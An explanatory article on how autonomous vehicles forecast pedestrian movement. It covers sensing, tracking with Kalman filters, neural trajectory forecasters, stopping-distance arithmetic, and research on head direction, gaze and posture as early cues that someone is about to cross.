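# How autonomous vehicles predict what pedestrians and other road users will do, and why body orientation, posture and gaze are hard to perceive in time

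## What does a self-driving car need to know about the people around it?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. Some of these cars still need a human supervisor. In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, the car drives the whole route while the person behind the wheel watches the road, ready to take over (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Others have no driver, like the taxis that Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs in more than ten cities. Waymo reports that its taxis have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

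Self-driving cars share streets with pedestrians, who make up 23% of the world's 1.19 million road deaths a year. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) cites this figure from the World Health Organization. A car at town speed needs many metres to stop, so its software has to act on what people are about to do as well as on what they are doing. Human drivers have the same problem. In Britain, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns them that pedestrians who are looking the other way, especially children, may step into the road without seeing the car. Drivers who follow that advice are using the direction of a pedestrian's head. Most self-driving systems have used less information about each person, representing them as a box and a record of how the box has moved.

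### From sensors to a plan

A self-driving car doing 50 km/h is 40 metres from a person standing at a kerb. Waymo (2020), in a safety report, summarises the software's job as answering four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. Engineers have traditionally built a separate piece of software for each question. Nebot and Berrio Perez give the usual order as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control.

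Most robotaxis sense their surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar fires millions of laser pulses a second and times their return. If a pulse bounces off the person at the kerb and comes back after about a quarter of a microsecond, that person is about 40 metres away. Together the returns form a point cloud, a 3D scatter of dots in which the person appears as a person-shaped clump. Cameras add colour and fine detail, and Waymo (2026) gives the resolution of its newest cameras as 17 megapixels. Radar measures speed and copes better than cameras with rain and fog. In a step called localisation, the software then matches the readings against a stored map to get the positions of the kerb and any marked crossing.

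Perception turns all this into objects. A detector finds the person and draws a bounding box, which is a rectangle in the camera image or an upright cuboid in 3D space. The cuboid consists of a label ("pedestrian") and seven numbers for position, size and heading. Some systems also estimate keypoints, which are the positions of joints such as shoulders, hips and knees and of landmarks on the head. Together, these describe how the person is standing.

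A single box doesn't show how fast a person is moving. The detector runs again on each new set of readings, many times a second, and a tracker links each new box to the earlier boxes of the same person. The software estimates speed and direction from this linked record, called a track. Prediction depends on this step, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). The track for the person at the kerb shows them staying in the same place, at a speed of about zero.

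The prediction module uses the track to forecast where the person will be over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed for the car that fit the forecast, and the control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The weakness of a chain like this is that each module receives only what the previous one passes on. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes how modules often pass on just a few selected quantities, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and how errors accumulate from stage to stage. If a person at the kerb looks over their shoulder at the traffic, the camera records it, but a detector that outputs only a box won't pass that information to the predictor.

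Partly for that reason, companies have been moving away from hand-designed interfaces. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build "end-to-end" networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, and its own design sits in between. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses the sensor data into objects and also into embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. A second network, the decoder, uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and propose a path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car drives it. Waymo has not made public what the embeddings hold about a pedestrian. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people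 think* describes an earlier Waymo research design in which an embedding might encode the position of someone's head, arms and legs, and its writer suspects that the cars use something similar. So a current robotaxi may well pass along more than a box.

### Wanting to cross, crossing, and where the person will be

"Will this person cross?" combines several questions, and research papers have often used the terms for them interchangeably. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes between them. An intention is a state of mind, such as wanting to get to the other side. An action is an event, such as crossing in front of the car. A trajectory is a series of future positions, such as how far to the left the person will be after one second and after two.

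A person at the kerb may want to cross but stand still for a minute because the traffic is heavy, or may move into the road without wanting to cross it. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of someone at a bus stop who steps off the kerb to see whether the bus is coming. A forecast based on movement alone could treat that step as the start of a crossing. For the next second or so the car should probably do the same, because the person is in the lane either way. After that, the intention matters a good deal, because someone looking for a bus will step back.

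Researchers can use a video recording to check a predicted action or trajectory, either by seeing whether the person crossed or by measuring how many metres separate the forecast position from the true one. The predicted action has to be in the future, because recognising that someone *is* crossing is easier than predicting that they will, as *TrajFusionNet* (2025) points out. A recording can't establish what the person intended, and the best method so far is to ask other people to judge it.

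PIE is a widely used collection of more than six hours of dashcam video from downtown Toronto. To label pedestrians' intentions, human viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and each label is the average of their answers. Rasouli and Kotseruba treat these labels as probabilistic estimates. They reject the intention labels in JAAD, an older dataset whose annotators marked bystanders as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to.

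In the PIE dataset, viewers judged that 1,285 of the 1,834 pedestrians with intention labels wanted to cross, while 499 of the 1,781 pedestrians in the action data crossed in front of the car. Most of that difference could exist without any errors, because the viewers were judging whether a person wanted to cross the street at all, perhaps further along or after the car had passed. A car that braked for everyone who wanted to cross would therefore often brake unnecessarily, even if its model predicted intention perfectly.

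### How many seconds the car needs

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the total distance is v × t + v² / (2a), and the car takes t + v / a to stop.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 21 m and 2.5 s to stop, assuming its software and brakes take 0.5 s to respond and it then brakes firmly at 7 m/s². It travels 6.9 m during the delay and 13.8 m while braking. At 30 km/h, it needs about 9 m and 1.7 s. The distance falls by more than half because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

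The 7 m/s² is a fairly cautious figure for a good road. In *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface*, Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues (2026) braked two modern cars as hard as possible and measured average decelerations of 8.8 and 9.4 m/s² in the dry. Deceleration was 13 to 15% lower on wet asphalt. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* gives a much larger effect, with stopping distances at least doubling in the wet, presumably because it has to cover worn tyres and polished roads, where rain reduces braking more. The table includes a mild and a severe wet case, plus a gentle stop at 3.2 m/s², the average for comfortable braking in Danish trials reported in Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour*.

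| Braking, after a 0.5 s delay | From 50 km/h | From 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 7 m/s² | 21 m, 2.5 s | 9 m, 1.7 s |
| Wet road, braking 15% weaker | 23 m, 2.8 s | 10 m, 1.9 s |
| Wet road, braking distance doubled | 35 m, 4.5 s | 14 m, 2.9 s |
| Comfortable stop, 3.2 m/s² | 37 m, 4.8 s | 15 m, 3.1 s |

The car's half-second delay is shorter than a human driver's. Britain's official stopping distances assume 0.67 s of thinking time, and the road safety charity Brake says a review it commissioned put the real average at 1.5 s. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react travels 14 m farther in that time than a car that takes half a second.

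If the person at the kerb steps off when the car is 15 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, and the software responds only to the step, 8 m remain by the time the brakes act. The car reaches the person's line at about 32 km/h, some 1.2 s after the step. By then, a pedestrian walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s is 1.7 m into the road and in front of the car. The car would have stopped with 6 m to spare if it had been travelling at 30 km/h, and would just have stopped in time from 50 km/h if the software had begun to respond half a second earlier. Half a second of warning can therefore decide whether there is a collision. Before the step there is no movement for the software to respond to, so any earlier warning has to come from something else, such as how the person stands, where they look, or the state of the traffic lights.

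How much warning a car needs depends on how it has to stop. Vinkestijn and You conclude from the braking that regulators require of new cars that a vehicle has to know two to four seconds ahead that someone will cross. An emergency stop on a dry street needs close to two seconds. A stop gentle enough not to throw the passengers forward, or one on a bad wet surface, can need more than four.

### Why the forecast is a probability, and why there are several

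Nobody can be certain what a person at the kerb will do three seconds from now, so models predict crossing as a score between 0 and 1. In the common research set-up, a model takes in 16 frames of video, about half a second, and outputs this score. Researchers choose a threshold and count any score above it as a prediction that the person will cross. The threshold need not be 0.5, and Vinkestijn and You tune it separately for each model they compare.

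If the scores are well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred people who get a score of 0.2 will cross. A car that braked hard for all hundred would be very unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to the traffic behind it, but ignoring them all would be worse. The score lets the car respond in between, for example by slowing from 50 to 40 km/h, which shortens the dry stopping distance from 21 m to about 14 m and gives the car time to collect more frames. How much a planner should slow the car depends on how much harm would come from braking unnecessarily and from failing to brake when someone crosses.

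A single probability still leaves out where the person would go, and a single predicted path is a poor way to add that information. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the person stays put and a 20% chance that they walk straight out, which would put them 4.2 m into the road after three seconds. The average of those outcomes is a person who drifts off the kerb and stands 0.8 m into the road, which hardly anyone does. It also hides the outcome the car most needs to plan for, in which the person is in the middle of its lane. Forecasting systems avoid this by producing several paths, each with its own weight, such as staying at the kerb, walking along the pavement or crossing. By 2020, Waymo was describing its software as predicting the many paths each road user might take, and it noted that pedestrians, though slower than cyclists, can change direction more suddenly.

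Some of those paths depend on the car. The person at the kerb may cross if the car slows and stay if it doesn't. A recording contains only the future that followed from the recording car's actual behaviour. Waymo has the same problem when it replays recorded drives in simulation, because the surrounding traffic moves exactly as it did on the day, whatever the simulated car does.

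## How does a car predict movement from bounding boxes, and what do boxes leave out?

A car's prediction software receives the person at the kerb as a short list of numbers. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded street scenes, is a typical example. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes its format, which gives each object's box a class, position, size, heading and velocity (speed and direction of travel). Prediction models get one second of history in 11 snapshots, so a person's whole past comes to about a hundred numbers. If the person is standing still, nearly all of them repeat from one snapshot to the next.

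### Assuming that people carry on as they are

The simplest forecast, called the constant-velocity model, is that a person will keep the same speed and direction. The software works out how far the person moved between their last two positions and repeats that step into the future. If someone moved 14 cm along the pavement in the last tenth of a second, the software predicts another 14 cm every tenth of a second, or 4.2 m after three seconds.

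Assuming that people will keep the same speed and direction works surprisingly well for pedestrians who are already walking. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared this constant-velocity model with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in places such as university campuses and walking zones. The networks could use 3.2 seconds of each person's movement, and every method predicted the next 4.8 seconds, in which an ordinary walker covers more than six metres. The constant-velocity forecasts were off by 0.39 m on average along the path and by 0.83 m at its end. The best network that made a single forecast was off by 0.44 m and 0.91 m.

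Other networks made 20 forecasts per person, and the usual scoring counted only the best one. When the researchers had the simple model make 20 forecasts too, by randomly varying its direction, its average error was 0.28 m, against 0.32 m for the best network. They also found that cutting off the earlier part of a person's history did not make the networks' forecasts worse. Most of the useful information in a pedestrian's track seems to be in the last step.

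In the scene Schöller and colleagues illustrate, the worst forecast was for a person who suddenly turned sharply, which they considered unpredictable from the person's earlier movement. A step off the kerb is the same kind of event. If a person is standing still, a constant-velocity model predicts that they will stay still, however far ahead it forecasts.

### Smoothing the track with a Kalman filter

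Detectors never draw a box in quite the same place twice, which makes speed hard to measure. If each box is about 5 cm off, two boxes a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is typically wrong by 0.7 m/s, half of walking pace. Trackers deal with this jitter by using a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity and of how uncertain each one is. In a tracker that runs ten times a second, each frame goes like this:

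1. The filter predicts where the box should be now, by adding velocity × 0.1 s to the old position. It leaves the velocity alone and raises the uncertainty a little, because the person may have sped up or turned.
2. The tracker matches the detector's new boxes to the predicted ones, so that each measurement goes to the right person.
3. The filter corrects its estimate: new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction). The gain K lies between 0 and 1. For a single quantity it equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance (roughly, the squared typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the detector. If the detector is shaky, R is large, K is small, and the filter mostly keeps its prediction.

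The filter also corrects its velocity estimate. If the box appears farther along than predicted, the person is probably moving faster than estimated, so the filter raises the estimate.

When a van hides a person and the detector returns no box, the tracker in *1st Place Solutions for Waymo Open Dataset Challenges* (2020) performs only its prediction step, because it has no new box to correct the prediction with. Repeating that step without corrections produces a forecast, and the *Survey on Vision-based Path Prediction* (2018) describes early path predictors that worked this way. The same few lines of arithmetic can therefore track a person, keep estimating their position while they are hidden, and forecast their path.

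Suppose the person at the kerb, whose speed the filter had estimated as zero, starts walking into the road at 1.4 m/s. For simplicity, suppose also that the filter runs at 10 Hz (ten frames a second) and closes 30% of the gap between its estimate and the true speed on each frame. The estimate is 0.42 m/s after one frame, 0.71 m/s after two and 0.92 m/s after three. After n frames it is 1.4 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) m/s, which passes 90% of the true speed on the seventh frame.

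Three frames take 0.3 s, in which a car doing 50 km/h travels about 4 m. A constant-velocity forecast made at that point predicts that the person will move 2.8 m over the next three seconds, but they will actually move 4.2 m. In the earlier example of the car 15 m away, half a second of extra warning let the car stop in time to avoid a collision, and the filter's delay takes up much of that half-second. A real person also takes a step or so to reach full speed, which adds to the delay.

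Tuning the filter to react faster also makes it react faster to jitter. The table compares four settings. The last column assumes a person standing still whose box is off by about 5 cm in each frame, with errors that are independent from frame to frame.

| Share of the speed gap closed per frame | Estimate 0.3 s after the person starts | Time to reach 90% of true speed | Typical false speed for a person standing still |
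|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 m/s | 2.2 s | 0.05 m/s |
| 30% | 0.92 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.16 m/s |
| 60% | 1.31 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.36 m/s |
| 100% (no smoothing) | 1.40 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.71 m/s |

Without smoothing, a three-second forecast would typically place a motionless person about 2 m from where they are standing, in a direction that changed from frame to frame. A car that acted on those forecasts would brake for many people on the pavement. With heavy smoothing the forecasts are steady, but a person who steps out is well into the lane before the estimate catches up. A full Kalman filter calculates how much weight to give each new measurement, but the result depends on values engineers choose in advance, including how abruptly they expect people to change speed.

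Nagy, Werghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Accurate State Estimation* that the ordinary filter, with its fixed motion model, is still widely used because it is fast. Its estimate drifts when an object's motion departs from the model, especially if the object is distant or hidden. Running several motion models side by side helps, but takes much more computation. Their filter adapts a single model to the object's motion. It tracked about as well as the several-model version and ran 1.72 times as fast.

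A tracker that follows body joints can still assume that they move at constant velocity. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) adds 3D keypoints to each person's record, then predicts each keypoint's movement this way.

### Forecasters that learn from tracks and maps

A constant-velocity forecast doesn't account for the kerb, the crossing or the traffic lights. Neural forecasters can use all three, and their standard design emerged within a few years, largely at Waymo.

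Earlier systems mostly drew the road and the recent boxes as a colour-coded image seen from above, then processed it with an image-recognition network. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead describes everything as short arrows. One second of a pedestrian's movement becomes ten arrows, one for each tenth of a second. Each arrow has a start point, an end point, attributes such as the object's type and the time, and a number showing which line it belongs to. Lane boundaries and the outlines of crossings also become chains of arrows.

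The network first combines the arrows in each line into one summary. It then relates the summaries to each other with self-attention, which computes how much weight each item should give to every other. The summary of a pedestrian's track can therefore include information about the crossing ahead and the car approaching it. A small final network turns the result into future positions. Gao and colleagues' network matched or beat the picture-based approach with 70% fewer parameters, but they tested it only on forecasts for vehicles.

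*TNT* (2020), also from Waymo and Google, added a way to predict several distinct paths. It starts with many places, for example a thousand, where the road user might be at the end of the forecast. The network scores these end points, keeps perhaps 50, draws one path to each, and scores the paths. It then drops near-duplicates and returns a handful with their weights. Because each path leads to its own end point, the forecast doesn't average staying and crossing into a single path.

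*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of the specialised parts with one attention network that takes tracks, road lines and traffic lights together. The version entered in benchmarks predicts 64 weighted paths, each with a spread that expresses uncertainty, and merges them into six. Training moves only the path closest to what actually happened towards that outcome, and adjusts the weights to favour that path. The other paths can still cover other possible futures.

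The model forecasts eight seconds of movement from one second of history. Its minADE on the Waymo dataset was 0.55 m, which is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the model's six predicted paths. This measure is lenient because a car doesn't know in advance which path will be closest.

Newer forecasters keep much of this design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo models trained on 447,000 hours of driving. The input is still box tracks, road lines and traffic lights, and the encoder follows Wayformer's design. The output has changed more. The model generates each road user's movement step by step from a fixed vocabulary of small displacements, much as a language model generates text. It does this for eight road users at once, so one person's next movement can depend on what a car did in the step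 before.

Waymo's cars no longer depend on tracks alone, because their decoder also receives the embeddings described earlier. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) still shows this arrangement.

### Two people, one box

Two people are standing at the same kerb. One has their back to the road and is talking to a friend, while the other has turned towards the road and is looking at the gap behind the approaching car. They are the same size and neither has moved for several seconds, so their tracks are effectively identical. A forecasting model that receives only tracks and a map has to give them the same forecast.

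The model's forecast may even be well calibrated. If people like the first cross 2% of the time, people like the second cross 38% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common, a forecast of 20% for everyone is right on average but wrong for both kinds. More training data would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* makes a similar criticism, that a bounding box doesn't show whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting, or what gestures they are making. The company says the direction of a person's head often indicates where they plan to go, while the body shows which way they are already heading. Waymo researchers Nayakanti and colleagues had already listed visual cues from pedestrians among the things their own forecaster's input misses. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Crossing Action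 Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints*, give the examples of people bending down, waving or pushing a cart.

The scaling results may reflect the same limit. Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction error fell steadily as they added computation, but towards a floor above zero. They suspect that the basic perception inputs are one cause, along with limited data and overlap between training examples. Some of the remaining error may come from human unpredictability, which no input would remove.

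A track also can't supply a direction for someone who is standing still. Trackers can get a heading from the detector or calculate it from the velocity, and *MCTrack* (2024) uses both. The calculated angle is arctan(v_y / v_x), where v_x and v_y are the two components of the velocity. For a person at rest, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and in practice jitter in the boxes determines the angle.

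The detector's own heading isn't much better. Seen from above, a car is a long rectangle whose shape shows its axis, but a person's footprint is small and nearly square. *BoxNet* (2019), a method for fitting boxes to lidar points, had an average orientation error about ten times as large for pedestrians as for its other classes, and the paper attributes this to the shape of their footprints. Heading errors can also affect path prediction. Wayformer rotates the whole scene to match the heading of the person whose path it predicts, so a wrong heading changes where the road appears to be. A network can learn to tolerate some of this error, but it still gets only one angle per person, which can't show that someone's head and body point in different directions.

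The class label can determine which futures the software considers. *TNT* places a vehicle's candidate end points along lane centrelines, because it assumes vehicles stay near lanes, and a pedestrian's on a grid around the person. If the detector labels someone pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, the end points lie along the road, and few or none represent the person walking across it. The label can also change repeatedly, as it did in the seconds before an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

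### The case for keeping boxes

Boxes are still used partly because they are so small. With boxes, a network receives a hundred numbers per person instead of having to organise many hundreds of thousands of pixels and lidar points for itself. Mu and colleagues, who want forecasters to use sensor data, acknowledge that training on boxes takes less computation and that boxes are easy to rearrange. An engineer can test what the car would do if the person at the kerb were half a metre closer to the road by changing one number and running the scene again. Doing the same with camera footage means generating new, realistic images from every camera.

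An engineer can also compare a box with the recording and measure its error, and a simple program can test whether the car's planned path runs through it. Neither check works directly on an embedding. Waymo gives this as a reason for keeping objects in its current design, where they support safety checks while the car is driving, large-scale simulation and automatic grading of its driving. Waymo says one layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Those checks need explicit positions and speeds.

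Boxes may also be enough most of the time. When Mu and colleagues added camera and lidar features to a track-based forecaster, its errors fell. Adding image features only for the detected road users helped least, while features for the ground and for objects outside the detector's categories helped more. They attribute this to a road user's box usually being sufficient to describe its motion, but also to each scene having only a few road users, which leaves little for the extra features to act on.

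That fits the constant-velocity results, but it doesn't show that boxes are enough at the kerb. Average error depends mostly on what most people are doing, which is walking along a pavement or standing on one. People about to go from standing to walking are rare in the data and barely affect the average, but they are the ones whose movement the car most needs to predict. A forecaster can therefore score well on average while doing no better than chance in the few cases where the car would have to brake.

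Because the forecast relies on so few numbers, small deliberate changes to a track can also mislead it badly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the error of vehicle forecasters by more than 150% this way. Some forecasters resist such changes much better than others. In tests on German roundabouts by Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, disturbances of up to 25 cm raised one model's average error from 0.12 m to 5 m and another's only from 0.54 m to 0.66 m. The most common defence is to train on disturbed tracks, according to *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Schumann and colleagues instead averaged the forecasts for many slightly randomised copies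 of the track. When they also trained the first model with the same kind of noise, its error under disturbance fell from 5 m to 0.49 m, but its error on undisturbed tracks rose from 0.12 m to 0.38 m. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrajRS* that defences without a proof often fail against better-aimed disturbances. They extended the averaging method to give pedestrian forecasters a guarantee against disturbances up to a calculated size.

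## What do head, gaze and posture reveal before a person steps into the road?

Two people standing still at a kerb have the same track, but a driver who notices one of them looking at the road will watch that person more closely. Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, tested how much such judgements depend on seeing the body. They showed people videos of natural traffic scenes and asked whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Besides the full scene, there were four masked versions, which hid the traffic, the feet, the head, or everything about the pedestrian except their position, according to Bundeswehr University Munich's *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*. Viewers made more mistakes only when they saw just the position, which is close to what a prediction module gets from a track.

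Hiding the head alone made no clear difference, so viewers don't seem to depend on any one part of the body. The head could still matter, because viewers may have got the same information from the legs and torso, especially when a crossing was about to begin. *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when viewers in an earlier video experiment described the cues they had used, 28% of their comments concerned head movements, 24% the way the person was walking, 16% the traffic, and 10% the legs and feet.

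### How early the head moves

People tend to look where they are about to go. In *Differences in gaze anticipation for locomotion with and without vision*, researchers recorded people walking along curved paths. The walkers' eyes pointed furthest into the bend, their heads a little less far, and their hips least. The order was the same in darkness, which suggests that people look ahead as part of steering, not only to see the path.

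A head turn can come only shortly before a change of direction. When a target moved to one side in *Altered steering strategies for goal-directed locomotion in stroke*, the healthy walkers began to turn their heads after 0.71 s on average and changed direction after 0.83 s. A car doing 50 km/h travels less than 2 m in the 0.12 s between. The order reversed when the target stayed straight ahead and the direction in which the scene seemed to stream past shifted. The walkers then changed direction first and turned their heads 0.8 s later.

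Someone standing still has to shift their weight before they can step. Theisen and colleagues describe a motion-tracking study in which the head and shoulders began to move forward 0.8 s before the ankle lifted for the first step, the hips 0.6 s before and the knee 0.3 s before. In the earlier example of the car 15 m away, half a second of extra warning was just enough to avoid a collision, so a car that recognised the lean within 0.3 s would gain that half second. But the first few centimetres of a lean are about as large as the jitter of a typical bounding box, so the car would probably have to track the shoulders themselves.

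A different behaviour, checking for traffic, gives several seconds of warning. In another study that Theisen and colleagues describe, people wore motion sensors on their heads while walking along a pavement beside a road. The researchers could detect from head turns that someone was going to cross, on average 3.8 s before that person had turned more than 20° away from their straight path. That is long enough for a gentle stop from 30 km/h, and nearly long enough from 50 km/h on a dry road.

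### Looking at the car and looking away from it

Theisen and colleagues tested whether head movements give earlier warning than walking speed. Their 36 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Each walked down an alley to a two-lane road 40 times. A car usually came from the left or right at 30 to 50 km/h and did not react to the pedestrian, who either crossed in front of it or waited.

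The researchers scored each cue by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks crossings above non-crossings. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They measured time from when the participant was 5.5 m from the kerb and about to get a view of the road.

| Cue | AUC over the first 3 s | AUC between 5 and 6 s, around the time people crossed the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the head was turning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
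| Walking speed | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The head was the better cue early on because people who were going to cross looked at the car and then quickly to the other side, to check that the road was clear there too. Those who were going to wait mostly kept looking at the car, so a rule that anyone looking at the car is about to cross would have been wrong for many of them.

The head's advantage may be smaller on a real street. People took about twice as long to stop on the treadmill as they do in traffic, which probably made walking speed less informative in the early seconds. When the researchers smoothed the head data differently, the head kept its early lead, but in some cases the difference was no longer statistically significant. The scores also compare each person's crossings with the same person's waits, whereas a car usually sees a pedestrian once and has no other crossings or waits by that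 person for comparison.

### How much a turned head changes the odds

In *Agreeing to Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) used the JAAD recordings of real streets and found that more than 90% of pedestrians looked at approaching traffic before crossing where there was no signal. Nine in ten of these looks lasted about a second or more, and the rest were quick glances.

A car that sees someone looking needs the probability that a person who looks will cross. This figure doesn't give that probability, which also depends on how many people look and then stay where they are. In the same recordings, 224 people looked and then crossed, while 92 looked and didn't. Even that ratio overstates how well looking predicts crossing, because the researchers chose clips that showed interactions with pedestrians from about 240 hours of driving.

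Vinkestijn and You measured how often crossers and non-crossers in the PIE recordings from Toronto showed each behaviour, including four seconds before the event. About 27% of their four-second test clips show someone who goes on to cross. The last two columns of the table combine that share with the frequencies they measured.

| Four seconds before | Crossers | Non-crossers | Chance of crossing if the cue is present | Chance if it is absent |
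|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 42% | 14% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 32% | 25% |

The calculation for the first row, using 1,000 pedestrians, goes like this:

1. 270 of them will cross, and 73% of those, or 197, have their heads turned to the road.
2. 730 will not cross, and 37% of those, or 270, also have their heads turned.
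3. That makes 467 people with turned heads, of whom 197 cross, which is 42%.
4. Of the other 533 people, 73 cross, which is 14%.

A turned head raises the estimated probability of crossing from 27% to 42%, and the absence of one lowers it to 14%. That is a useful change, but most people with turned heads still don't cross. A car that stopped only for people with turned heads would stop for 270 who weren't going to cross and fail to stop for 73 who were.

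Moving towards the road hardly distinguishes the two groups at this range, and a clear difference appears only in the last two seconds. People who are standing still are less likely to cross. Vinkestijn and You group standing still with head direction as a sign of planning, but a tracker can also detect it. Head direction is the only one of the three cues in the table that can't be obtained from a bounding box.

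If the cues were independent within each group, the person at the kerb who is standing still with their head turned to the road would have a 28% chance of crossing, and the one standing still and facing elsewhere would have an 8% chance. The cues probably overlap, so the true figures will differ somewhat. The 28% is close to the car's 27% estimate before it detected either cue, so head direction mainly helps here by identifying the person who is less likely to cross.

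All of these probabilities depend on the starting share of 27%. On a street where only 5% of the people near the road cross, the same turned head would raise the chance of crossing to about 9%, and not turning the head would lower it to about 2%. A car would need to estimate the starting share from the location, for example from whether there is a marked crossing, before it could infer much from head direction.

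### When gaze adds to head direction

The eyes can point in a different direction from the head. To measure how much that matters, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had 51 people walk to a goal in a virtual shopping street in Delft while one or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The experiment produced 537 usable walks, with headsets recording where people's heads and eyes pointed.

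The researchers trained a small neural network to predict where each person would be over the next two seconds from the previous two. The basic version received the person's movement and their distance from the shuttles, and other versions also received head or gaze direction. The table gives the average error at the end of the two seconds. The angle is between the person's direction and the shuttle's, so at 45° the shuttle came from behind and to the side, and at 135° it came from ahead.

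| Angle | Movement only | With head direction | With gaze direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 27.2 cm | 26.4 cm (3.1% less) | 25.8 cm (5.4% less) |
| 90° | 21.3 cm | 20.8 cm (2.4% less) | 20.7 cm (2.7% less) |
| 135° | 23.9 cm | 23.1 cm (3.4% less) | 23.0 cm (3.8% less) |

Gaze helped most at 45°, where people had to turn their eyes and heads a long way to see the shuttle and the two often pointed in different directions. At 135° the shuttle was already in view, eyes and head mostly lined up, and gaze added almost nothing to head direction. Across all angles, gaze's advantage over head direction was too small to be conclusive after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

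The benefit also depended on how far ahead the network predicted. At half a second, gaze made no useful difference, because a person's current movement already determines where they will be. From one second onwards, gaze cut the error by about 4%. Facts about the situation, such as the angle, whether the shuttle would yield and how many shuttles there were, made forecasts slightly worse up to one second but cut the error by 5% at two seconds. Gaze and situation together cut the error by 8.5%, nearly the sum of their separate effects, so they seem to carry different information.

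Gaze improved the two-second forecast by only about 1 cm, which wouldn't change what a vehicle does. But that is an average over every part of each walk, and the benefit could have been larger when people were deciding whether to go. The headset also limited how far people could see to the side, which reduces eye movement, so Li and colleagues expect gaze to have a larger advantage over head direction on a real street.

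In one study, researchers replaced the direction of gaze with a simple label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle, and the forecasts got slightly worse than with no gaze information at all. They suggest this is because the label discards the direction and speed of the eye movements between objects.

### People who don't follow the pattern

In the JAAD recordings, the camera caught 261 pedestrians both before and during their crossing, and 37 of them (14%) crossed without looking. Rasouli and colleagues give a figure of about 10% for all crossings. In more than half of these cases the car was over ten seconds away or was stopping, and nobody crossed without looking when it was less than two seconds away. Not looking was therefore mostly reasonable, because the car posed little threat. The Highway Code warns about people who walk out in front of a close car without looking, but they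 are rare, and there are too few recordings to learn much about them.

This makes the absence of a look hard to interpret. Someone who hasn't looked, such as a person staring down at a phone, is less likely to cross, but if they do cross, they are less likely to have seen the car and to stop or hurry out of its way. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021), a paper on detecting eye contact from images, treats intention and attention separately because someone may intend to cross without having seen the car they should yield to. A planner may need both estimates, since a 14% chance of crossing could justify more caution for a distracted person than for someone watching the car.

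Other pedestrians look but don't step out. Some are waiting for a gap, and whether they cross depends on what the car does. Rasouli and colleagues found that, at places without a traffic signal, most people who crossed after looking did so when the driver slowed down or stopped. Others may be looking for a bus or a friend, and they can face the road for a long time without intending to cross.

Elderly pedestrians in the JAAD dataset looked for about a second longer on average before crossing than adults and children did. Theisen and colleagues note that eye-catching objects draw people's attention, especially children's, so a child's head direction may be a weaker clue to where the child is going. Neither virtual-reality study can show how children or elderly people behave. Theisen and colleagues tested people aged 19 to 46, partly because of the risk of falling on the treadmill, and Li and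 colleagues tested mostly university students.

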